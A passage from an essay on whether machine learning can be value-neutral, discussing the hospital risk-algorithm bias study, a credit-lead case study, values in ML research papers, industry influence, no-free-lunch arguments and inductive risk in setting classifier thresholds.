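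| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, though that share remained far below 46.5%. Each model did best on its own target, so the hospital could not choose between them by comparing their accuracy.

The people who made the final decisions did not correct the problem either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, which is not significantly different. The doctors could see information from patients' records and had the authority to choose differently, but the score still largely determined who got help. This counts against the view that technical staff can leave value judgements to whoever uses their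 results.

A defender of neutrality could say that this was an ordinary scientific mistake. If the developers wanted to find sick patients, cost was a poor measure of sickness, and other researchers showed this with evidence. Menon and Stegenga's account supports this reply, since forecasts of cost and of illness don't contradict each other, just as counts of arrests and of convictions don't. The error was to treat a forecast of cost as a forecast of need. Nothing in the study suggests that the developers' racial politics influenced their choice of measure.

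But calling it a mistake assumes that the programme's purpose was to help the sickest people. Obermeyer and colleagues grant that predicting cost was reasonable, because the programme was partly meant to save money. It could also have aimed to prevent as many emergencies as possible, which would favour predicting avoidable costs. Medical records can't show which purpose matters most. The choice of target was value-laden because justifying it requires a judgement about what the programme is for. This is true even if the developers chose cost out of habit or because insurers already had the data.

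After the study, the researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two groups then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped developers would start auditing their products before using them on patients.

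The case is now a standard warning. In 2022, *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* used it to explain why auditors should ask whether a prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. Checking models already in use has proved harder, and in 2024 *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* reported that there was still no agreed quantitative method for doing so routinely. A 2026 paper, *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, describes the original finding as limited to one medical centre, but this is misleading because the manufacturer replicated the finding nationally.

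### How a company settled on a credit score

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes how a company team chose a target, a process the hospital study does not cover. One of the two researchers spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company. The project was for a subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, that collects the details of people with poor credit who want to finance a car and sells these "leads" to dealers. CarCorp wanted to improve the quality of its leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

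Staff disagreed about what "quality" meant. Some thought it depended on a person's salary, and others on whether the dealer had the car the person wanted. They eventually agreed that a good lead for a dealer was someone the dealer would finance, so the data scientists would have to match people with dealers. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, and the team decided it didn't have enough data.

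The team turned to credit scores instead. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that differed by supplier. The business analysts then offered a shortcut based on market research and industry lore, which suggested that dealers were much more likely to finance people with scores above 500. Lead quality thus became a yes-or-no question of whether someone's score was above 500. The models did barely better than chance for people near that line. The team considered buying more data but decided against it, and the company halted the project two months later.

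The two targets would have treated borrowers differently. Matching would have given almost everyone some chance of reaching a dealer, but it would have catered to the dealers' existing preferences, including any prejudices. The cut-off would have excluded everyone who scored below 500, even though dealers had perhaps financed some people like them before, but it might also have introduced dealers to borrowers they usually overlooked. Passi and Barocas do not think either target is obviously fairer. The team never explicitly debated the question, and its decisions depended much more on the available data and the price of more data than on anyone's moral beliefs.

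The case offers little evidence that practitioners' politics shape their work, as some critics think. But it also conflicts with the view that the client chooses the end and technicians find the means. As Weber would have expected, CarCorp's staff agreed on a goal but understood it differently. The data scientists then influenced which understanding prevailed by reporting what they could predict. The evidence is limited because it comes from one project whose model never reached customers, though Passi and Barocas saw similar dynamics in the company's other projects.

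More recent interviews suggest that this way of working is not limited to one company. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 data scientists in education and healthcare about how they construct target variables. The interviewees weighed validity, meaning whether the target measures what it is supposed to, against how well they could predict the target, how simple it was, what resources it required and whether it would work elsewhere. They were often flexible about validity, but several had fixed minimums for predictive performance. One interviewee who was modelling the complications of diabetes started with heart disease, found it hard to predict, and switched to kidney function. This interviewee was trying to demonstrate a new method and said that a model for use in a clinic would have called for more caution.

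Accuracy is an epistemic value, so someone who prefers the more accurate of two heart disease models is still neutral by the ideal of value-neutrality. Using accuracy to choose between predicting heart disease and predicting kidney disease is different, because high accuracy shows that a disease can be predicted from the data, but not that patients or doctors need that prediction.

The name a team gives its target can also contain a judgement. Another interviewee measured the "academic work ethic" of new university students by comparing their school grades with the grades that their test scores predicted. Students with lower grades than predicted supposedly had a poor work ethic. The measure did match later outcomes such as graduation, so it probably detected something real. But a student whose grades suffered because of a night job could get the same result as one who never studied, and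 describing that result as a poor work ethic implies that both students were at fault.

Practitioners can catch such problems if they look beyond accuracy. One person Guerdan and colleagues interviewed had built a model that predicted coeliac disease test results well, but then noticed that doctors had tested only patients who already seemed ill. The clinic wanted to use the model on everybody. The interviewee could not solve this problem and abandoned the project.

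### What machine-learning papers prize

A field's standards also affect which problems its members work on and what they count as success. For *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues studied these standards in 100 NeurIPS and ICML papers, choosing the most cited from each year in 2008–09 and 2018–19. Six researchers read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and marked every sentence that presented something as desirable. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

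Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and efficiency in 84%. None mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons. In justifying their projects, 68% of the papers mentioned no societal need, and only 4% rigorously explained how the work would meet one. Two of the hundred mentioned possible negative effects.

These results do not show that machine learning violates the value-free ideal. Birhane and colleagues define a value as any property that people consider desirable in this kind of research, so their list includes epistemic values. Performance and generalisation are close to Kuhn's accuracy and scope. A defender of the ideal could read these figures as evidence that researchers mostly value what they should.

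The study's closer reading of the papers is stronger evidence against that defence. Researchers nearly always measured performance by the share of predictions that were correct, counting every case equally. If 2% of the people in a dataset have a rare disability, a model could be wrong about all of them and still be 98% accurate. This measure may be appropriate for some purposes, but using it is a choice about how much it matters to be wrong about each group, and the papers did not discuss that choice. Similarly, researchers who praised efficiency usually meant that it let them build something larger. Only 15% of the papers that cited efficiency as a benefit also cited needing few resources.

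The researchers deliberately chose influential papers, so the study's percentages do not describe machine learning as a whole. Pairs of annotators agreed only moderately about which values a paper expressed (0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), but they agreed much more about which values were most common. All the papers also predate NeurIPS's requirement for broader-impact statements. Silence about society does not always indicate indifference, since there may be nothing useful to say about society in a paper that proves a theorem about optimisation.

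Jiang, August and colleagues (2025) partly address the problem of selection in a much larger study, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, which classified 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used lists of telltale words to find those values in the rest. The word lists scored between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the value, on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1.

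Jiang and colleagues' results support the claim that AI researchers emphasise performance, generalisation and novelty. They also show that values vary across computer science. Papers on operating systems stressed efficiency and performance, while those in interdisciplinary fields such as human–computer interaction were more likely to mention openness and less likely to mention novelty. So a field's priorities depend partly on its members, not only on the nature of computing. But abstracts are short and written to promote papers, and authors may discuss social effects elsewhere. The results also cover only what authors present as valuable, not who benefits from their work.

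### From prizing performance to centralising power

Birhane and colleagues go further and argue that the field defines its main values in ways that centralise power among those who already have a lot of it. The fullest argument for this step is in Dotan and Milli's *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2020). They begin with the fact that different kinds of model succeed in different conditions. One may do better with a thousand examples and another with ten million, so which one wins a comparison depends on how much data the judges provide. The same is true of computing power.

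Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, usually needs a lot of data and computing power. In 2012 a deep-learning model won a contest based on ImageNet, a database that has grown to more than 14 million images. Dotan and Milli argue that this success attracted researchers to deep learning and led them to judge other methods in the conditions that suit deep learning best. Companies then built software and chips for deep learning, which made it more attractive still. Organisations with huge datasets and many computers gained an advantage over researchers without them.

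This is plausible, but large companies benefit from the conditions under which researchers compete, not from the value placed on performance. If a conference limited every entrant to the same small dataset and one computer, researchers would still be competing on performance, and a poor university could win. A count of how often papers praise performance therefore can't show that power has become more centralised. Showing that would require evidence that smaller institutions lost ground where benchmarks came to require more resources. Birhane and colleagues say only that the growing presence of companies is "consistent with" values that centralise power, and attribute the stronger causal claims to others.

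Large models can also make research easier for people with few resources. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, discuss models that one group trains on a large amount of data and others adapt to their own tasks. In medical imaging, a laboratory in a low-income country could adapt such a model with far fewer scans than it would need to train its own. Baxter and Germani think these models currently reduce inequality more than they increase it, but warn that users could become dependent on the countries that host the models. They do not measure either effect. Both may be real, since a laboratory can gain tools while losing influence over which tools exist.

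### Companies and the research agenda

Companies have become more prominent in machine-learning research. In Birhane and colleagues' sample of highly cited papers, the share with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. Including papers with corporate funding raises those figures to 45% and 79%. Companies were less prominent in the conferences as a whole. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis by Ahmed and Wahed in which 30% of all ICML papers and 35% of all NeurIPS papers had corporate authors in 2019.

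Studies of funding give a much lower figure. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022. The two kinds of study measure different things, because a company's employees may write a paper without acknowledging separate funding.

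Industry-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for those with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also found that industry-funded papers cited one another somewhat more than other papers cited them, but this tendency was even stronger among papers with other kinds of funding. The data end in 2022, so they do not cover the industry's rapid growth since then, and they leave out work that companies publish outside conferences, such as the technical report on GPT-4.

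Citations show influence but not its cause, since companies may steer the field or may hire researchers who would have been influential anyway. In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched 10,772 conference papers from 2015 to 2019 to see who took up new topics first. They found that companies were about two years ahead of universities on certain fashionable topics, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. This fits the idea that companies lead and universities follow, though both could have been responding to the same discoveries at different speeds.

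The study also gives a reason not to blame companies for everything the field neglects. Words such as "fairness", "privacy" and "safety" were almost as common in company papers as in university ones. Researchers can use the word "privacy" without taking privacy seriously, but the result suggests that moving research into universities would not by itself make it more concerned with society.

None of these studies tests whether companies' money changes what researchers conclude. Such influence would directly threaten the value-free ideal. Readers of the papers would have struggled to judge this for themselves. Hagendorff and Meding found that 15% to 20% of purely academic papers acknowledged a company, but only three of the more than ten thousand papers explicitly addressed conflicts of interest. NeurIPS began requiring disclosure of financial conflicts in 2020.

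### True answers to badly chosen questions

Defenders of neutrality reply that a biased agenda can still produce true answers, as it did with the hospital's cost forecasts. On this view, the remedy is to fund research on the neglected questions, which researchers can still answer neutrally.

Critics can accept that each answer is true and still object to the overall impression, as with the report on missed court hearings. Passi and Barocas discuss financial-aid leveraging, an American practice in which a university predicts how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. Suppose a university has $20,000 a year, enough to cover one poor student's full tuition. It could instead offer $5,000 each to four richer students who would otherwise go elsewhere. The rest of their fees would bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. The predictions might all be correct, but Passi and Barocas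 summarise one critic's view of such cases: "a poorly formed question returns undesirable, if correct, answers".

The problem gets worse if nobody asks the other questions. If university managers have precise figures for lost revenue but none for how many poor students would graduate with more help, they will find it easier to defend the discounts. Similarly, Green's map of predicted theft would leave out most wage theft. Decision-makers tend to give more weight to what somebody has measured, and they often can't tell which measurements are missing.

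This rejoinder gives analysts no reason to adjust an estimate to compensate for the gaps. But leaving the choice of question to the client works poorly when the client doesn't know there was a choice. The hospital could not have weighed cost against illness as a target unless someone had told it that the two would select different patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found this out by training only a few extra models on records the hospital already had.

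## Whether learning from data itself requires social values

Suppose a client has chosen a target with full knowledge of the alternatives, and the team has collected good data. The computer still has to generalize from past cases to new ones. If even this step requires social values, nobody can build a neutral predictive model, however carefully they choose the problem. Otherwise, the value-free ideal can apply to at least one part of machine learning.

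The difficulty is underdetermination, which means that the same data fit more than one general conclusion. Suppose the reoffending team's records show that police rearrested 10% of defendants with one past arrest, 20% of those with two and 30% of those with three. These figures exactly fit a rule that each past arrest adds ten percentage points to the risk. They also exactly fit a rule that the risk rises this way up to the third arrest and then levels off. For a defendant with four past arrests, the first rule predicts a risk of 40% and the second predicts 30%.

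More records of the same kind would not help. Records of people with four arrests would settle that case, but the rules could still give different answers for people with five. Ratti, in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, makes the same point about a program that uses height and weight to tell French bulldogs from Boston terriers. If the program could choose any rule, many rules would make equally few mistakes on the dogs in its training data but give different answers for the next dog. Somebody has to limit the rules it can choose from. Computer scientists call the resulting assumptions the algorithm's inductive bias, a term that doesn't imply prejudice.

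### The idea that machine learning needs no theory

Some scientists and journalists believe machine learning avoids this problem by letting the data "speak for themselves". Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this belief the theory-free ideal and argues that it is confused. "Theory" here includes any prior knowledge or ideas about the thing under study. Since data alone never determine a prediction, a method without any theory could not predict anything.

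Andrews's main example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers used a great deal of biology. They gave the system comparisons between related proteins, because amino acids that tend to change together may be touching in the folded protein. They also wrote a loss function that penalised shapes with the wrong geometry where amino acids join.

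The contrasting example comes from research on which genes are active in individual cells. Biologists often compress large datasets into a two-dimensional picture and look for groups of cells in it. Supporters of this method praise it for relying on data instead of human hypotheses. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a simple, known shape, and the resulting picture obscured the shape and showed groupings that did not exist.

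Two hand-picked cases can't show that explicit theory usually improves results, and AlphaFold also benefited from very large databases. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, argue that people mostly build machine-learning models without regard to the relevant field's theories, and that the models depend on theory only in a weak sense. But a team that knows nothing about criminology still needs some assumption to choose between 30% and 40%. The disagreement is therefore about how closely the assumptions relate to the particular subject, not about whether a team needs any.

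Andrews takes no position on whether science can be free of values, but the AlphaFold case is relevant to that question. Its designers' assumptions about how amino acids join have no obvious connection with politics. The fact that learning requires assumptions does not by itself show that it requires social values.

### Johnson's argument

In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson offers such an argument. She sets aside biased data and engineers under commercial pressure, and asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no worldly interests could produce a value-free algorithm for use in real decisions. Her reasoning goes as follows:

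1. Data alone never determine a conclusion about new cases.
2. Anyone who draws such a conclusion must therefore add assumptions, which Johnson calls "canons of inference". In science these include Kuhn's epistemic values, such as simplicity and consistency.
3. The value-free ideal allows epistemic canons and excludes social and political ones, so it needs a clear boundary between them.
4. There is no such boundary, because social and political values affect which epistemic canons people choose and what those canons amount to in practice.
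5. Algorithms therefore cannot be value-free, even in principle.

The fourth step comes from Helen Longino, who in articles from the mid-1990s compared Kuhn's list with one drawn from feminist work on science. Her list includes novelty, a willingness to recognise many different kinds of thing, and usefulness for human needs. The lists sometimes conflict. For instance, Kuhn valued consistency with accepted theories, while a scientist who values novelty wants theories that differ from them. Longino argued that if the accepted theories leave women out, a scientist who insists on consistency helps to keep them out, and a scientist may favour novelty to change that. Either preference can have a political basis, so she denied that Kuhn's list was purely epistemic.

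Johnson finds two arguments here. One, which she calls the justification argument, concerns the reasons people give for relying on one value instead of another. One engineer might choose a model with a fixed form, such as a straight line, because it is simple, while another might prefer a flexible model because it can capture more variety. If asked why simplicity matters more in this case, the first engineer will probably mention what the program is for and where people will use it. Johnson thinks these facts depend on social and political ones.

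The constitutive argument is that the content of an epistemic value depends on how a society is arranged, so an engineer could follow only epistemic values and still bring in social ones. Johnson's example is the sleeping drug Ambien. American regulators approved it in 1992 at the same recommended dose for men and women, after trials that did not account for average sex differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice the appropriate dose. Many women who took the drug at night still had enough in their bodies the next morning to impair their driving. On Johnson's account, the original researchers wanted a simple theory with as few kinds of patient as possible, and they arrived at a theory about men because their society treated men as the standard case.

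The example shows how a political assumption can look like a technical simplification to people who share it. But it was also an ordinary scientific mistake, because a single dose for everybody implied something false about women, and better data exposed the error. Researchers who cared only about the truth would have had a good reason to check. Johnson could answer that researchers can't decide which of their countless simplifications to check just by caring about truth, and that women's social position helps explain why this one lasted for two decades. That is plausible, but it is a claim about what caused the error. In Ward's terms, a value can cause a choice without justifying it, and nothing justified the assumption that women needed the same dose as men.

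The justification argument overgeneralizes. Longino gave good reasons to think that politics can decide between consistency and novelty in certain fields, but this does not show that it always does. A team with only fifty records might choose a straight line over a flexible curve for the sake of accuracy, because the curve would follow chance variations in so small a sample. The team also has to know what the program is for, but Weber thought scientists could choose the best means to a given end without judging the end.

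### The no-free-lunch theorems

In *Machine Learning, Theory Choice, and Non-Epistemic Values*, Dotan wants an argument that does not depend on particular cases. She observes that critics can dismiss examples like the sleeping drug by saying that scientists sometimes fall short of their own standards, or that values matter only in politically sensitive fields. A mathematical theorem about all learning would rule out both replies.

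Dotan uses the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert helped establish in the 1990s. Roughly stated, all learning algorithms do equally well on unseen cases when their performance is averaged over every possible situation, with each given equal weight. When there are only two possible answers, they do no better on average than a coin toss.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with a person who eats oatmeal on three mornings and tries to predict each day whether it will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. Two forecasters both predict a tasty bowl on the first day. After that, one expects each day to be like the day before, and the other expects it to be different. In the table, T means tasty and N means not tasty.

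| What happens | Mistakes if the forecaster expects repetition | Mistakes if the forecaster expects a change |
|---|---|---|
| T T T | 0 | 2 |
| T T N | 1 | 1 |
| T N T | 2 | 0 |
| T N N | 1 | 1 |
| N T T | 2 | 2 |
| N T N | 3 | 1 |
| N N T | 2 | 2 |
| N N N | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 12 | 12 |

Each forecaster makes 12 mistakes in 24 predictions. Each predicts one history perfectly, gets every day wrong in another, makes one mistake in each of three others, and makes two in each of the remaining three. The same is true of all 128 possible methods of forecasting the three days, including those that ignore the past.

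Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, concludes that predictive accuracy cannot favour one theory over another unless people make assumptions about the problem. She then considers other epistemic values, such as simplicity. People can't defend simplicity by saying that simple theories are more accurate, since the theorem rules out accuracy as a basis for choice. Simplicity would need another epistemic defence, and Dotan doubts there is one. She argues that the natural solution is to use non-epistemic values.

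The weak point is the equal weighting. Only two of the eight histories begin with two tasty bowls, and the third bowl is tasty in only one of them. If both histories are equally likely, the forecaster cannot learn anything about the third bowl from the first two. The same would be true after a hundred tasty bowls. Giving every history equal weight therefore means assuming that nobody can learn from experience, and in such a world all learning methods are naturally equally useless. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that Wolpert never justified this assumption.

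Equal weighting also depends on how someone describes the possibilities. In a well-known puzzle, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to two centimetres. If every length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than one centimetre. But if every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do, because a one-centimetre cube has an eighth of the volume of a two-centimetre cube. Someone has to choose between lengths and volumes before spreading the weight equally, so equal weighting is not a neutral starting point.

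A weaker result, which does not need equal weights, is that any algorithm for learning from data alone does badly in some situations where another algorithm does well. Sterkenburg thinks this is enough for the first step of Dotan's argument, since that step requires only that people add assumptions to the data. But it leaves Dotan in much the same position as Johnson. She maintains that the theorems raise a different problem from ordinary underdetermination, while Sterkenburg regards them as a more precise statement of it. Either way, Dotan still has to show that the added assumptions must be social or otherwise non-epistemic.

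### What justifies a learning rule

In the December 2025 revision of his paper, Sterkenburg answers both arguments by dividing a learning algorithm into a general rule for learning, which people use on many subjects, and a set of assumptions about the particular subject. He argues that there can be epistemic reasons for both the rule and the assumptions.

His main example of a general rule is empirical risk minimisation. The team first specifies a class of candidate models. In the reoffending project, each candidate might predict a rearrest for everyone with more than a certain number of past arrests, with a different cut-off for each candidate. The algorithm counts each candidate's mistakes on the training data and selects the candidate with the fewest. The "risk" is a model's probability of error on a new case, and the "empirical risk" is its error rate on the training data.

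Mathematicians have proved that this rule works well in a specific sense. If the class contains M candidates and there are n training records, then on average

error of the selected model ≤ error of the best model in the class + √(ln M / 2n).

With 1,000 candidates and 10,000 records, the last term is about 1.9 percentage points. With a million candidates, it rises only to 2.6 points. But with 1,000 candidates and 100 records, it is 18.6 points, which is too much for most purposes. Similar guarantees cover many infinite classes, with a measure of the class's complexity replacing M.

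Sterkenburg and Grünwald compare this rule with its reverse, which selects the candidate with the most mistakes. Similar mathematics shows that the reverse rule selects a model close to the worst in the class. A team with a good class of candidates therefore has an excellent epistemic reason to prefer the model with the fewest mistakes, whatever the team's politics. This is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems. In a world without patterns, the best and worst candidates would both typically be wrong about half the time, so the guarantee would still hold but would be useless.

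The guarantee also gives a reason to value simplicity, since the last term is smaller for a smaller class. A team can restrict its candidates for the sake of accuracy, without any attachment to the status quo. This weakens Johnson's case, but the problem with the sleeping drug remains. If every candidate in a small class ignores the patient's sex, the rule will find one close to the best of them, but women may still get the wrong dose. The guarantee compares the selected model only with others in the class, so it can't show that the team left out a better one.

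The argument also applies only if the training records and the new cases are independent samples from the same source, and a change in police tactics could make next year's defendants different from last year's. Sterkenburg acknowledges that theorists adopt this assumption partly because it makes the mathematics easier. Because large neural networks have extremely complex classes of possible models, the classical theory also does not explain why they do so well on new cases. The argument therefore supports a simple risk formula more directly than it supports the networks behind today's chatbots.

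### Beliefs about the subject

The team still has to choose the class of candidates. Sterkenburg replies that the team can base this choice on its beliefs about the subject. A chemist who examines a sample of a salt might conclude that every other sample will have the same crystal form, because they already believe that each crystalline substance has one characteristic form. That belief could be wrong, but the chemist relies on it because it seems true, which is an epistemic reason.

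Bayesian learning, another general method, makes the role of such beliefs explicit. A person assigns each hypothesis H a probability before seeing the evidence E, and then updates it with Bayes's theorem:

p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E).

The straight-line and levelling-off rules fit the arrest records equally well, so p(E | H) is the same for both. If the team thought levelling off was three times as likely as a straight line before it saw the records, it should still think so afterwards. Its initial opinion might come from studies of other courts or from a wish to see fewer people in jail. Bayes' theorem works with either, so it neither excludes political values nor requires them.

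A sceptic will ask what justifies relying on the studies of other courts. Any answer will involve more evidence and more assumptions, which the sceptic can question in turn, indefinitely. This is David Hume's problem of induction, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have solved it. But Sterkenburg points out that the lack of a final epistemic justification does not show that values must take its place. If nothing ultimately justifies induction, values don't either. Wanting fewer people in jail, for example, is not evidence that people with four past arrests are less likely to reoffend.

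People have to stop asking for justifications at some point, and Johnson suggests that values might also enter here, because she thinks deciding where to stop is a practical matter. Sterkenburg answers that this assumes designers must actively decide where to stop. A team with a deadline sometimes does, and then a practical value determines how long it checks its assumptions. This is different from letting a value determine the answer, unless the team stops checking as soon as it gets a result it likes.

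### The 1989 digit reader

Sterkenburg tests his account on the system that LeCun and colleagues built to read handwritten digits. Its designers knew that people can recognise a shape by combining small local features, that a detector for a feature in one part of an image is likely to be useful in other parts, and that shifting or slightly distorting a digit doesn't change which digit it is. They therefore made the network reuse the same settings across the image. This reduced the number of settings it had to learn, and LeCun and colleagues used learning theory to explain why that should help it read new digits correctly.

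These are epistemic reasons, but they did not determine the whole design. Ideally, training would minimise the number of digits the network misreads. However, a tiny change to one setting usually leaves that number the same, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the setting. LeCun and colleagues instead minimised the squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct ones, which changes smoothly. Their method improves the settings step by step and only approximates the best solution. They also had to choose the mathematical function for each unit in the network and how to set the random starting values.

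Convenience and the limits of computing also influenced these choices, which evidence and epistemic values did not fully determine. Sterkenburg concludes that people inevitably rely on some non-epistemic reasons when they turn a theory of learning into a working algorithm. He also concedes that his division between stating a problem and solving it is less clear in practice. The loss function belongs partly to both, because it defines what counts as a mistake and also has to suit the training method. He thinks it plausible that social considerations from elsewhere in a project can affect the learning algorithm in this way.

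### Is saving computing time political?

Johnson and Dotan are therefore right that designers need non-epistemic reasons, but their general arguments do not establish this. The details of how people build algorithms are better evidence, and in the case of the digit reader, those reasons are mostly practical.

Sterkenburg leaves open whether practical reasons belong with the ethical and social values that interest Johnson. He quotes Brown, who considers them "no less problematic than other nonepistemic values". Brown's view makes sense as an objection to a strict value-free ideal, which excludes practical values along with moral ones. But a choice is political only if it affects who gets what, and LeCun and colleagues' decision to square their errors does not seem to have changed anyone's rights, money or status.

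The same kind of choice can become political when it affects people's interests. The reoffending team might compare its candidate models on a tenth of the records to save computing time. If that sample included only a few women, the team could fail to notice that a model performs poorly for women, who would then be harmed by the decision to save time.

Two networks trained from different random starting values can be equally accurate and still disagree about particular cases. If they read digits on mail, this might affect which letters go astray, and a postal service could choose between them by tossing a coin. If they assess defendants' risk, it might affect who goes to jail, and a team that wants to justify its choice will need a moral or political reason. Learning from data is equally underdetermined in both cases, so the need for that reason comes from the consequences in court.

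Johnson could reply that she limited her claim to algorithms that affect people's lives. She argues that if a society is unjust, an algorithm that reproduces its patterns will perpetuate the injustice, while one that does not will predict badly. Adopting an algorithm therefore involves a value judgement about which of these outcomes to accept. Ratti similarly worries about the assumption that the future will resemble the past. This assumption is harmless in the natural sciences, but Ratti argues that it can erode people's agency when institutions apply it to them. For example, a court might hold a defendant's record against him when he is trying to change.

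Both objections are serious, but they are mainly about adopting and using predictions. A team can correctly forecast that police will make more arrests in a heavily policed neighbourhood without approving of the policing or recommending jail for anyone. The loss function is harder to separate from politics, because the team has to choose one before the computer can learn anything. The digit reader's designers could treat every misread digit as equally bad. If the reoffending team also weights its errors equally, it treats jailing someone who would not have reoffended as just as bad as releasing someone who does.

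## Who decides which errors matter: thresholds and fairness measures

The argument from inductive risk, that scientists have to weigh the costs of their errors, is older than machine learning. C. West Churchman made it in a 1948 book on experimental inference, and Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave it its best-known form. Rudner thought it too weak an objection to neutrality that scientists choose their problems or have human feelings, and he wanted to show that even a perfect scientist has to make value judgements. He reasoned as follows:

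1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept a hypothesis, a scientist must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

For example, a scientist should be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but could accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound on weaker evidence. Rudner also mentions the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to satisfy themselves that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wonders what probability they demanded, and whether they consciously considered the question.

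Researchers often avoid the question by following a convention. Many announce an effect only if chance alone would produce a result as strong as theirs less than 5% of the time. There is "nothing sacred" about such levels, according to a statistics textbook Rudner quotes. A data scientist may follow the convention without thinking about values, but its popularity is a poor reason to think 5% is strict enough for a claim that could keep people in jail. A good reason has to mention what would happen if the claim were false.

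The term "inductive risk" comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. In 2000 Heather Douglas extended the argument from the final verdict to earlier steps, arguing that scientists also risk harmful mistakes when they choose a method, classify their data and interpret them (recounted in Harvard and Winsberg 2022, *The Epistemic Risk in Representation*). Johnson applies the argument to machine learning with the example of a program that recognises human shapes. An accuracy of 75% is a nuisance but acceptable if the program switches on the lights in an office, but it should be close to perfect if the program tells a self-driving car when to brake.

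### A threshold for flagging people

The argument becomes exact for a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories. Suppose the reoffending tool estimates the probability p that police will rearrest a defendant, and the state wants it to flag some defendants for detention. The tool can make two kinds of error. It raises a false alarm (false positive) when it flags someone who would not have reoffended, and it makes a miss (false negative) when it fails to flag someone who does reoffend. Let C_FP measure how bad a false alarm is and C_FN how bad a miss is. For simplicity, assume that correct decisions do no harm.

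Flagging the defendant has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, because it is a mistake only if the person would not have reoffended. Not flagging the defendant has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

The table applies this rule to a defendant with a 30% risk.

| Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Defendant at 30% risk |
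|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | Flagged |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | Not flagged |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | Not flagged |

The evidence about the defendant is the same in every row. Someone who thinks a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm should flag the defendant, and someone who thinks the two are equally bad should not.

More data would not end this disagreement. When the team was unsure whether its tool was as accurate for women as for men, it could test more women until people worried about different errors agreed. But even with a perfect estimate, a judge may know only that three in ten people like this defendant will reoffend, and must still decide what to do with all ten.

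The formula also lets us infer from a threshold how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. A threshold of t makes sense only if a miss is (1 − t)/t times as bad as a false alarm, so detaining everyone whose predicted risk is above 10% makes sense only if a miss is nine times as bad. A state might choose 10% simply because that fills the available cells, without anyone considering this ratio. In Ward's terms, the ratio would not have motivated the choice, but the state would need to defend something like it to justify the detentions.

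It is unrealistic to assume that correct decisions do no harm, since jail also harms people who would have reoffended. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, gives a more general formula that includes the value of correct outcomes. If every detention does 1 unit of harm, whoever the person is, and a miss does 4, the threshold rises from 20% to 25%. The team therefore has to decide whether harm to a future offender counts, which is also a moral question.

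### Costs built into training

A team can set a threshold after training a model, and a client can change it later. Karaca (2021) argues in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling* that the consequences of errors can also affect how the team builds the model, through the loss function. The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre at DePauw University, explains Karaca's distinction between cost-insensitive training, which gives every error the same weight, and cost-sensitive training, which gives some errors more weight than others.

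Suppose a team trains a cancer classifier to treat a missed tumour as ten times as bad as a false alarm. The model will label more healthy people as ill than it would with equal weights. A hospital that sees only the labels can't tell how much they reflect the scans and how much the weighting. If its doctors also fear missed tumours, they may respond to borderline results with extra caution and so count the harm of a missed tumour twice.

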